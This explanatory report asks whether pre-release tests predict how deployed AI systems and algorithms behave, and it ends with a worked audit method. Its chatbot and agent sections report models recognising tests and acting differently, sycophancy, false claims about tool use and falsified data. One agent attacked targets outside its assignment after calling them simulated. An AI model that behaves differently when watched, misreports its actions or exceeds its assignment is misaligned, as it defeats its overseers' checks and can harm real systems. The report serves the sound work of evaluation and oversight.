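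The cars have since driven more than 270 million miles without a driver. Waymo calculates that through June 2026 they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). This figure matches the simulated 82% only by coincidence, because the simulation covered rare fatal crashes in one suburb and the new figure covers all injury crashes. Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on how well it matched the human drivers to its own roads. But only a very large matching error could account for the whole reduction, so the tests correctly predicted fewer crashes.

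In November 2026, several Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but its cars kept running on city streets. The company says there were no collisions or injuries.

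Both sets of facts can be true, because the crash rate doesn't count a car that enters a closed road and hits nothing. Even if it did, such failures would be too rare to change the rate noticeably. Suppose cars met a freeway closure once every 500,000 miles and handled one in ten badly. That would make 54 failures in 270 million miles, or one every 5 million miles. For a road worker inside the closure, the one-in-ten failure rate would matter much more. Waymo had also opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so it had far less experience on freeways than in cities.

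The average over all miles gives strong field evidence on whether the cars are safer overall, but it doesn't show whether a car recognises a closed road, which needs a separate test. A tester can stage closures on a track or in simulation, with cones, flashing lights and police cars in unusual places. Real closures will still include arrangements that nobody staged, so the company has to record near misses and wrong turns in use, as well as crashes.

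### Sorting the failures

These cases don't support a general rule that tests work or that they fail. The reasons for the failures differ, and so does the chance of catching each one before release:

| What went wrong | Example | What could have revealed it before release |
|---|---|---|
| The test cases were a different mix from the live ones | Smart Check's excess of flags | Trying the cut-off on a random sample of ordinary applications |
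| The developer measured a different outcome from the one users cared about | Epic's first version | Repeating the developer's test with the hospital's own definition of sepsis |
| The data arrived in a different form | Toronto's kidney images | A silent trial, which did reveal it |
| Equipment changed later | British mammography machines | Nothing, unless someone knew that the upgrade was coming |
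| The main measure left out an important situation | Waymo at freeway closures | Staged closures, if testers had thought of the right ones |
| Nobody has established the cause | The reversal of bias in Amsterdam | Possibly another trial without consequences, on new applications |

The first three are mostly failures of test design, and they are evidence for better checks before release. The change of equipment is evidence for monitoring, and Waymo's closures show a need for both. Smart Check's reversal doesn't clearly support either. The city needed live measurement to discover it, but if an unreliable label caused it, more live measurement with the same label wouldn't explain it.

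### How to settle the question

Six or seven cases can show how forecasts fail but not how often. Researchers choose what to study, journalists prefer to report failures, and vendors prefer to publish successes. Epic reported that 731 hospitals used the second version of its sepsis model by August 2025, but the 2026 study covered only four health systems. The model might have performed better or worse at the other hospitals.

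Registered predictions would give much better evidence of whether tests predict results in the field. Before release, the vendor or the buyer would file a forecast with someone who can't alter it later. The forecast would include the measure, the people it covers, the cut-off, the definition of a correct answer, the date of the check and a predicted range, such as "between 50% and 70% of flags will be right in the first year". An independent team would measure the outcome and publish it even if the customer had stopped using the system by then, because otherwise the worst forecasts would be missing from the record.

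If 100 vendors each gave a range they were 90% sure would contain their system's field result, about 90 of the results should fall inside. If only 60 did, buyers would know that they should trust test results much less than vendors do. Vendors could cheat by filing uselessly wide ranges, like 5% to 95%, so the register would also have to reward narrow ones. It could compare each forecast with a crude guess, such as the average field result of similar systems. If the forecast were no more accurate than that guess, the vendor's test would have given the buyer no useful information about performance in the field.

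Parts of this already exist. MASAI's main question and 20% margin were fixed before the results came in. Amsterdam published something close to a forecast when it described its planned pilot in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, under *Researchworthiness*. The city wrote that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process "on almost all sensitive characteristics" and picks out applications worth investigating better than a staff member can. But the entry gives no numbers, which is one reason the city and the journalists could disagree about how badly the pilot had gone.

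A forecast would cost the hypothetical city almost nothing. In the vendor's test, 60 of 100 flags were correct, and with so few flags the true figure could easily be anywhere between 50% and 70%. The city could write that range into the contract and compare it with the results of the first 1,000 investigations. If only 220 of those found an error, the city could then investigate a few hundred applications drawn at random. A low error rate among them would suggest that the test contained too many suspicious cases. If errors were as common as in the test, the model would have become worse at recognising them, and changing the cut-off would probably not help much.

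## Do tests predict behaviour in use? Evidence from chatbots and agents

The hypothetical city's model takes the same form from every applicant and returns one number, so its vendor can forecast a single percentage. Suppose the city also puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about benefits. People can type anything, and one message may mention unpaid rent, a divorce and a bad back, so a test set covers only a tiny part of what they will ask. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. The underlying model's developer may update it several times a year. Recent models can also often distinguish a test from a real conversation, and they may behave differently when they detect a test.

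AI agents have the same problems, and they are harder to solve. An agent is a model that carries out a task by operating software, for example by searching files, running code or sending messages. It may take hundreds of steps, and a mistake in one can affect all the later ones.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company had run beforehand. The model generally did well on fixed test sets for maths, coding, chat and personality. Safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user could cause, which doesn't include flattery. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares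 it with the old one, people seemed to like the update. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said it "felt" slightly off, but nobody had told them to look for sycophancy, and no release test measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the good test results, despite the experts' vague unease.

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so even this quick correction may have come too late for many people.

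The A/B test was a pilot with real users, which usually counts as better evidence than a test set. It failed to detect the sycophancy because it measured whether users were pleased. OpenAI thinks one likely cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training and testing therefore relied on much the same proxy, user approval, so the test was unlikely to reveal a flaw in it. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 conversations come from people about to make a rash decision, and the new version encourages all 20. If they enjoy the encouragement, the approval rate rises, and a larger test would only measure that approval more precisely.

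Better testing might have prevented this. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but no release test checked for it, and anyone comparing the spec with the tests would have found the gap. OpenAI said it would add such a test and let behaviour problems block a launch. However, a test is much easier to write after users have reported the fault, and OpenAI concedes that it can't predict every issue and needs real-world use to spot the subtler ones.

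### Three faults outside the model

In August 2025, many users got worse answers from Claude although Anthropic hadn't replaced the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the problem to three faults in the systems that run the models.

On 5 August, Anthropic's systems began sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4, about 0.8% at first, to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Meanwhile, a second fault, a wrong setting on some servers, occasionally made models insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The third fault came from a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip, and could make a model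 ignore the most probable next word. An older patch had hidden this bug until engineers removed the patch, thinking they had fixed the underlying problem.

Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback until late in the month. Its tests and trial releases to small groups had missed the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and may still give the right final answer, and the test scores varied too much by chance to reveal a small drop. Anthropic's privacy rules also limit engineers' access to conversations, so they couldn't easily examine the bad answers.

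Suppose a model normally gets 90% of a 1,000-question test right, but only 50% when requests go to the wrong server. With 0.8% of requests misdirected, the expected score falls to 89.7%. Chance alone typically moves such a score by about one percentage point, so nobody would notice. With 16% misdirected, the score would fall to about 84%. Testers could notice that drop, but only if their questions passed through the same systems as users' requests. The fault also affected some users much more than others, which the average score doesn't show, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, that user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too.

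No test of the models before release could have found faults that engineers later introduced in the equipment around the models. This is good evidence for continuous checks, although the regular evaluations Anthropic was already running failed to catch the faults. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters and developed more sensitive evaluations, and it has said it would run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

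### Right once or right every time

A model's answers vary even when nothing around it changes. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how much this matters for tasks most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The Google researchers wrote four versions of each of 136 tasks and gave all 544 questions to 18 models, six times each.

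The five best models got 96% to 98% of the answers right on a single try. The researchers then estimated how often a model would answer all four versions of a task correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers. On this measure, the five models averaged 85.8%, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Gaps between models widened, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trailing GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and 29.4 points on all 16.

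If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The top models did better because their mistakes clustered on particular questions. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it got wrong only sometimes. Repeating a question can reveal inconsistent answers, but testers also need to vary its wording and details. When one of the 12 best models failed at a task, it usually failed on only one of the task's four versions.

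Scores also depend on how much reasoning a model does before it answers, which a customer may lower to save time or money. GPT-6.2 Astra's score falls from 92.4% to 74.3% at the low setting. If the city goes by the first score but buys the cheaper setting, its chatbot will be less reliable than it expects.

*Humanity's First Exam* can't show how often chatbots fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in a trial group had got wrong. People got 90.8% of the original questions right, but nobody tested them on all 16 tries. Which measure matters depends on the use. Someone who asks the city's chatbot a single question needs one right answer, and if the chatbot is right 97% of the time, the city should expect 30 wrong answers per 1,000. An agent that reads 16 documents before it pays a claim needs to read all of them correctly.

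### Tests that models recognise

Test scores are also misleading if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real conversations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of test prompts as tests. A test with 10,000 prompts would produce about one failure instead of 100, so the tester would estimate the rate of misbehaviour at a hundredth of its real value.

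Researchers measure this ability, called evaluation awareness, in several ways. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) applied three measures to GPT-5.2. First, the researchers showed transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or a real user. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It seemed to rely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the chatbot or wanted help with schoolwork.

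The researchers also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. In tests for scheming (secretly pursuing aims the developers didn't intend), the model wrote that its alignment was being tested in 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. They found metagaming, or reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the answer, in 61.9% of the scheming tests and 0.12% of real conversations.

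These figures differ so much partly because a model that can identify a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. It may also recognise a test without writing this down. In June 2026, Anthropic described evaluation awareness in its model Claude Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized". Researchers can detect unwritten awareness by examining a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness* summarises Anthropic's findings for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, whose internal activity suggested that it suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behaviour tests.

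Models seem to be getting better at recognising tests. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research described a training run in which this awareness rose from 2% early on to 20.6% late in the run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model in September, includes newer results from Apollo. At a very high reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, but Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because awareness was so high and testing lasted only three days.

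A model that recognises a test distorts the result only if it behaves differently because of it. Researchers from Apollo and OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that such recognition had already influenced the results of some alignment tests. A model may be careful when it expects a grader or careless when it thinks nothing is real, so the error can go either way. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which the internet seemed to be available. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and that the institute couldn't tell how much this depended on Astra's suspicion that the targets were fake. The institute noted that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of the environment as simulated before they acted outside their assignments,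 so a model that calls its target fake may still attack a real one.

### Tests made from real conversations

A test is harder to recognise if it consists of real conversations. Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation, and it has four steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove details that identify the users.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply.
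3. Have another model, with fixed instructions, label the replies that show a particular kind of misbehaviour. Their share of all replies is the forecast.
4. After release, label real replies in the same way and compare the rates.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of GPT-5 from August 2025 to March 2026. The simulation removed most of the clues that a conversation was a test. The copy of GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the simulated conversations as tests, and nearly the same share of the real ones.

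Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with results from Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's collection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They used both methods to predict whether nine kinds of forbidden content would become more or less common in each of three new versions. In 13 of these 27 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13, and Challenging Prompts in 7. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties, because no version had failed any of the extremism prompts, so their results couldn't be ranked. Over all 27 cases, the scores were closer, with 20 correct for deployment simulation and 16 for Challenging Prompts.

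Predicting the actual rates is harder. The researchers forecast 20 rates for GPT-5.4, and the following four, which include some of the best and worst forecasts, show how much the accuracy varied:

| Per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Content about violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Made-up facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
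| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This behaviour tripled, although it was forecast to nearly disappear.

Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as with GPT-5.2. They were closer than that assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Among the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they were closer for 8. Developers care most about the rates that change, so the method is more useful than the overall result suggests, although nobody knows in advance which rates will change.

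The largest errors came mostly from the test set-up and much less from changes in what people asked. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 redo its own real conversations, some of the rates were still far from the real ones. They calculate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, instead of 21, with a perfect copy of the live environment. OpenAI suspects that the main cause was a difference in the software that generated the replies, which it says it has since fixed. The Toronto hospital team had a similar problem with its image files.

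This study comes close to the registered predictions that would show whether tests work in the field. The researchers filed their first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release in March 2026. After the release, they improved the method and filed new forecasts before anyone on the team had seen the results. They found and corrected two errors after seeing the results, so they don't treat the advantage over Challenging Prompts as confirmed. The conversations are also private, so outsiders can't check the count.

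Outside auditors can make rougher forecasts without the company's permission by using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on 100,000 of these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better 64% of the time, which is only modestly better than chance.

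A forecast can also go out of date while a version is still in use. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one version's time in service than between that version and the next. OpenAI changed the standing instructions during these periods, so the model itself may not have caused the variation. Similar concerns date back to at least 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4 had become much worse at identifying prime numbers between March and June. Critics pointed out that the original test contained only primes. A model that switched from nearly always answering "prime" to nearly always "not prime" would fall from an almost perfect score to almost zero without losing any ability. The change in behaviour still matters to anyone who relied on the old answers.

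### Replaying an agent's work

Agents are harder to replay because their tools act on a changing world. If the new model deletes a file that the old one kept, the old record doesn't show what would happen next. Letting an untested model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' replies, using about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. To check how realistic this was, they showed a judge model a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real. At first the judge chose the simulated run only 11.6% of the time. They then gave the simulator the original run, the code as it had stood at the time, records of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

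OpenAI used this method to compare GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In 54,218 replayed tasks, a monitoring model flagged 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Serious violations are actions a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. But Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% for the original runs by various models. Models can therefore sometimes recognise replayed work as a test. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. Stated awareness probably doesn't explain the improvement, but unstated awareness could still have contributed.

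The digital bank Nubank uses simulation more modestly, to screen customer-service agents. According to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), the bank can simulate 100 conversations in under ten minutes, and these simulations have caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. The tools return invented data, so the simulations can't fully reproduce the systems behind them. The bank uses simulation results to decide which changes to develop further, and bases its release decisions on results with real customers.

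### What would settle the question

OpenAI's 12 correct predictions out of 13 come from three releases by one company. The rates for different kinds of forbidden content may also rise and fall together, so this is weaker evidence than 13 independent trials would be. Stronger evidence would require several companies to register forecasts for every release over a year or two, with the labelling instructions fixed, and let an outside body measure the live rates. The forecasts would need to be more accurate than simply assuming that each new version's rate will match the old version's.

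The city could do this on a small scale for its chatbot. Before an update, it could run 500 of last month's questions through the new version and have caseworkers check the answers. If they found 15 errors, the city would forecast an error rate of about 3%. A month after the update, the caseworkers could check 500 live answers. If 40 of those (8%) were wrong, the city could run the live questions through the test set-up. A low error rate in that test would point to a fault in the live system, while a high one would suggest that people had started asking harder questions.

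Forecasts cover only the behaviours that someone has chosen to count. OpenAI might have filed accurate forecasts for GPT-4o in April 2025 and still missed the sycophancy. The outside body should therefore also read a random sample of live conversations after each release and record any serious fault that no forecast covered. The sample would probably miss a fault that occurs once in ten million conversations, so testers would still need to construct dangerous situations.

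Researchers could measure how much evaluation awareness matters by giving a model the same tasks in two forms, assigned at random. One form would have the usual signs of a test, and the other would be closely modelled on real conversations. Researchers would need to check, partly by examining the model's internal activity, that it recognised the first form as a test much more often than the second. If the model misbehaved in 1% of the realistic tasks and 0.1% of the obvious tests, ordinary test scores would understate that behaviour by a factor of ten. If the rates were the same, evaluation awareness would matter much less for that behaviour.

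## How a continuous audit is run, step by step

Tests predict behaviour in use only some of the time, so before a system goes live, an organisation has to plan how it will measure that behaviour. Suppose the hypothetical city has used its model for six months, during which it received 10,000 applications and the model flagged 800. The city has enough investigators to examine 500 applications. An auditor who works for the city, but outside the benefits office, has to find out whether the model does what the city bought it to do.

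### Fixing the object and the norm

The auditor has to know exactly which system is under audit. Here the system includes the vendor's current model, the city's cut-off score and data feed, and the caseworkers' decisions on flagged applications. If the vendor updates the model in April, the figures for January to June cover two systems, and the auditor should report those from before and after the update separately.

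The city also has to write down its norm before anyone sees the figures. It might choose these rules:

- At least half of the flags in each part of the city are right.
- The model flags at least half of the applications that contain errors.
- No district's flag rate is more than 1.5 times the city average.
- An "error" is a mistake that changes the payment by at least €20 a month.

Without the last rule, an investigator could count a misspelt street name as an error, and the share of correct flags would rise even though the model had not improved.

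The dispute over COMPAS shows why an audit needs to set its norm before examining the records. US courts use this program to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica compared its scores for about 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among those who didn't, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants as medium or high risk, but only 23% of white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a rating meant much the same for both groups. Of the people rated medium or high risk, 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white defendants did reoffend. Both sides calculated correctly from the same records, but they couldn't use those records to resolve the dispute because nobody had decided beforehand which of the two rates had to be equal across groups.

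Better data wouldn't have helped, because the two figures are linked. If p is the share of people who reoffend (or, for the city, the share of applications with errors), then

share of blameless people wrongly flagged = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × recall

Suppose the city's model has 60% precision and 60% recall in two districts, and errors occur in 10% of applications in the first and 20% in the second. The model then wrongly flags 4.4% of error-free applications in the first district and 10% in the second. To equalise those rates, the city would have to accept a different precision or recall in each district. Amsterdam faced the same choice and made it before its pilot, so the journalists could judge the city by the measure it had chosen.

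A norm may also need a comparison. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how people misread California's reports on driverless cars under test. Companies had to report their test mileage and their "disengagements", the times when the automated driving stopped or a person took over. The reports were useful for following one company's tests, but people also used them to rank companies that drove on different roads in different conditions. Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", a statement, made in advance, of the claim, the outcome, the number of opportunities for that outcome, the conditions of use and the comparison. To claim that its model is better than the old process, the city needs the old process's error rate on similar applications, which it may no longer be able to collect after release.

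### Deciding what to log

The same applies to much of the other evidence. If the city doesn't store an application's score when the model produces it, the vendor may not be able to reproduce it after the next update. The city should therefore agree with the vendor on a record for every application, flagged or not:

| What to log | What the auditor can't do without it |
|---|---|
| The input exactly as the model received it | Tell a faulty data feed from a faulty model |
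| The score, as well as the flag | Work out what a different cut-off would have done |
| The model version and settings | Separate results from before and after an update |
| Why the city examined the case (random draw, high score or complaint) | Pick out the random sample |
| The caseworker's decision, its date and the reason | See whether caseworkers check flags or simply accept them |
| The result of any appeal | Correct findings that later turned out to be wrong |

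For the chatbot, the record would include the question, the answer, the standing instructions and any documents the chatbot looked up. The auditor also needs information for dividing applicants into groups, which the city could keep in a separate file that only the auditor can link to the scores. Data protection law determines whether the city may keep all this, and for how long.

*Statement 38* of an Australian government standard for public agencies requires them to monitor performance and drift against metrics defined in advance. For unintended consequences, it suggests tracing how people use the system's outputs and checking whether some groups aren't using the system at all. The second check needs data from outside the system. If older people abandon the online form halfway, for example, they never receive a score, so they don't appear in the log of scores.

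### Drawing the sample

The auditor can compare flag rates for all 10,000 applications because a computer does the counting. But people have to check which flags were right, and they can examine only 500 applications, so the auditor draws 200 at random from the 800 flagged applications and 300 at random from the 9,200 unflagged ones.

Investigators find errors in 60 of the 200 flagged applications, or 30%. That suggests about 240 errors among all 800. They also find errors in 6 of the 300 unflagged applications, or 2%, which suggests that the model missed about 184 among the other 9,200. In total, about 424 applications contain errors, and the model flagged about 240 of them, so its recall is about 57%.

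If the city had checked only flagged applications, it would have learned that 30% of the flags were correct, but it could not have calculated the 57%.

The estimate of missed errors is rough because it rests on six cases. The true error rate among unflagged applications could be anywhere from 0.7% to 4.3%, so the model may have missed between about 70 and 400 errors, and its recall could be between 38% and 78%. Checking more unflagged applications would narrow these ranges, but each of those investigations will probably find nothing. If all 500 investigations had gone to flagged applications, they would have found about 150 errors instead of 66. The audit also shouldn't harm the 300 unflagged applicants it checks, so the city can pay them on time and examine their papers afterwards.

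A random sample contains few rare cases. Suppose the auditor suspects that the model does badly on paper forms, which clerks type in, and that only 200 of the 9,200 unflagged applications came on paper. A random sample of 300 would include about seven of them. In the next audit, the auditor could instead use a risk-based sample, checking 100 of the 200 paper applications and 200 of the 9,000 online ones. The auditor would then have to weight the results by each group's share of the unflagged applications. If investigators found ten errors on paper and four online, the unweighted error rate would be 14 in 300, or 4.7%, which implies about 430 missed errors among all 9,200 applications. This estimate is far too high because paper forms make up a third of the sample but only about 2% of the unflagged applications. The correct estimate is 10% of 200 plus 2% of 9,000, or 200 missed errors.

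Complaints also help find faults, but the auditor should leave them out of these calculations because people who complain aren't a random sample.

### Establishing the right answers

All these figures depend on the investigators' judgement. If investigators know that the model flagged an application, they may check it more carefully. Suppose the 300 unflagged applications really contained 12 errors, but the investigators found only 6 because they trusted the model and expected none. The true number of missed errors in the city would be about 368, and the true recall would be 39%, but the auditor would calculate 57%. To prevent this, the auditor can mix the 500 applications together and hide the model's scores from the investigators.

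Some applications will have no clear answer. An applicant may have moved away, or a landlord may refuse to confirm the rent. If investigators can't settle 10 of the 200 flagged cases, the share of correct flags could be anywhere from 30% to 35%. The auditor should report that range, or at least follow a rule that the city set in advance. Otherwise the benefits office could argue for whichever way of counting those cases made the model look better.

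It also helps to have two investigators independently examine some of the same applications. If they disagree on 8 out of 50, the definition of an error probably needs revising, and a small difference between districts may only reflect which investigator got which files. Appeals arrive even later, so the auditor could publish a provisional figure after three months and a final one once most appeals are over.

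### When an AI model does the checking

The city's chatbot gives many more answers than caseworkers could read. The city could have a second AI model read them all and mark the bad ones, a method called LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model). The judge also makes mistakes. Suppose caseworkers test it and find that it marks 90% of bad answers (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of good answers unmarked (its specificity). In one month, the judge marks 8% of the chatbot's answers as bad.

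Let θ be the true share of bad answers, p the share the judge marks, q₁ its sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. The marked answers consist of bad ones that the judge caught and good ones that it marked by mistake:

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for θ:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1) = (0.08 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.03/0.85 ≈ 3.5%

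About 35 of every 1,000 answers are bad, and the judge catches 32 of them. It also wrongly marks 48 of the 965 good answers as bad, so it flags 80 in total. If the city reported that 8% of answers were bad, its figure would be more than twice the real rate of about 3.5%.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI judges, with the sensitivity and specificity estimated from a calibration set of answers that people have labelled. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to GPT-5.4, which judged whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used those rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. They repeated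 the calculation 10,000 times with randomly varied papers and error rates, so that the range they reported included their uncertainty about the judge.

The correction is unreliable when the calibration set is small and bad answers are rare. If caseworkers estimated the 95% specificity from only 200 good answers, the true figure could easily be 92% or 97%. At 92%, the corrected rate of bad answers is zero, and at 97% it is 5.7%. With 2,000 good answers, the range for the corrected rate shrinks to roughly 2.4% to 4.7%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of whether AI models recommend items that exist in a catalogue, the specificity estimate for a film catalogue rested on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero, which is impossible. The correction is also unreliable when the judge is weak. If sensitivity and specificity add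 up to barely more than 1, the denominator is close to zero, and a small error in either produces a large error in the result, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains.

A good calibration set can also go out of date. If the city reuses last year's set after the vendor updates the chatbot, it assumes that the judge's error rates haven't changed. But the new version may write more fluently, causing the judge to miss more bad answers. It is safer to have caseworkers label a fresh random sample every month and compare their verdicts with the judge's. Suppose the judge marks 45 of 500 answers as bad and the caseworkers mark 22. The judge's rate is 4.6 percentage points too high, so the city subtracts 4.6 points from the judge's 8% rate for the whole month and gets 3.4%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* covers a refined version of this method, called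 PPI++, which adjusts how much weight the judge's verdicts get.

The auditor also needs to calibrate the judge separately for each group. Suppose 3.5% of the chatbot's answers are bad in both English and Turkish, but the judge's specificity is 95% in English and 90% in Turkish. The judge would flag 8% of the English answers and 13% of the Turkish ones as bad. The city might then spend months looking for a fault in the chatbot's Turkish answers when the gap came from the judge's errors.

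People who label answers shouldn't see the judge's verdict. In the catalogue study, the labelling form displayed it, and the paper acknowledges that this biases labels towards the judge's verdict. The study also checked whether its judge favoured models from the same company and found almost no difference. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework mostly by Google staff, recommends using a judge from a different model family and validating it against human experts. That seems sensible even when a check finds no favouritism, because related models may share blind spots that its designers didn't think of.

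### Comparing the results with the limits

For the benefits model, the auditor now has the investigators' findings and can divide them by group. Suppose half of the city's applications come from the north and half from the south:

| | North | South | Whole city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 300 (6%) | 500 (10%) | 800 (8%) |
| Flagged applications checked | 75 | 125 | 200 |
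| Errors found among them | 33 (44%) | 27 (22%) | 60 (30%) |
| Estimated number of wrong flags | 168 | 392 | 560 |
| Unflagged applications checked | 153 | 147 | 300 |
| Errors found among them | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The south's flag rate is 1.25 times the city average, within the limit of 1.5. If the city had set only that limit, the nightly comparison would have shown no problem. But fewer than half of the flags are correct in each part of the city, and the south is much worse, with more than three-quarters of its flags wrong.

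The estimated recall of 57% meets the city's second requirement, but so few missed errors turned up that the auditor can't rule out a true figure below 50%. The sample contains almost no information about whether recall differs between north and south, because that comparison rests on three errors in each. The auditor should report this as unknown, because an equals sign in a published table would lead people to think someone had looked for a difference and found none.

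### Responding to a finding

The finding goes to a named official, in this case the head of the benefits office, who has to answer by a fixed date. The city should decide beforehand which response each result requires, or the office will be tempted to call every breach minor.

The auditor uses the logs to find the cause of the fault so that it can be corrected. Suppose the auditor compares the logged inputs for the 98 wrong flags in the south with the original applications. In 60 of these cases, the applicant used a paper form and the clerk left the rent field blank, but the model received a rent of zero. The city can repair the feed. If that takes a month, it can restrict the system in the meantime by not scoring paper forms.

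The office might prefer to raise the cut-off, and the auditor can estimate the effect from the scores the city logged. Suppose 80 of the 200 flagged applications in the sample scored above a higher cut-off, and 44 of those contained errors. The share of correct flags would rise to 55%, which meets the first requirement. But the model would then flag only about 176 of the 424 faulty applications. That is a recall of 42%, which fails the second requirement, so the city can't fix the model by moving the cut-off alone.

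If the trouble began with an update, the city can roll back to the previous version, provided the vendor has kept that version and it still accepts the current form. When nobody can find the cause, or the harm is serious, the city has to withdraw the system. The city then needs another way to choose whom to investigate, which may have its own faults, as Amsterdam's old process did.

Repairing the system doesn't help people it has already harmed. The benefits office should also look for refusals that relied on the false rent of zero and reopen them, whether or not the applicants appealed.

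The auditor then records the norm, the version, the sample, the result, the official's answer and the date of the next check. A finding should stay open until a new random sample meets the limit, because an engineer's statement that the feed works again does not show that the system meets the limit.

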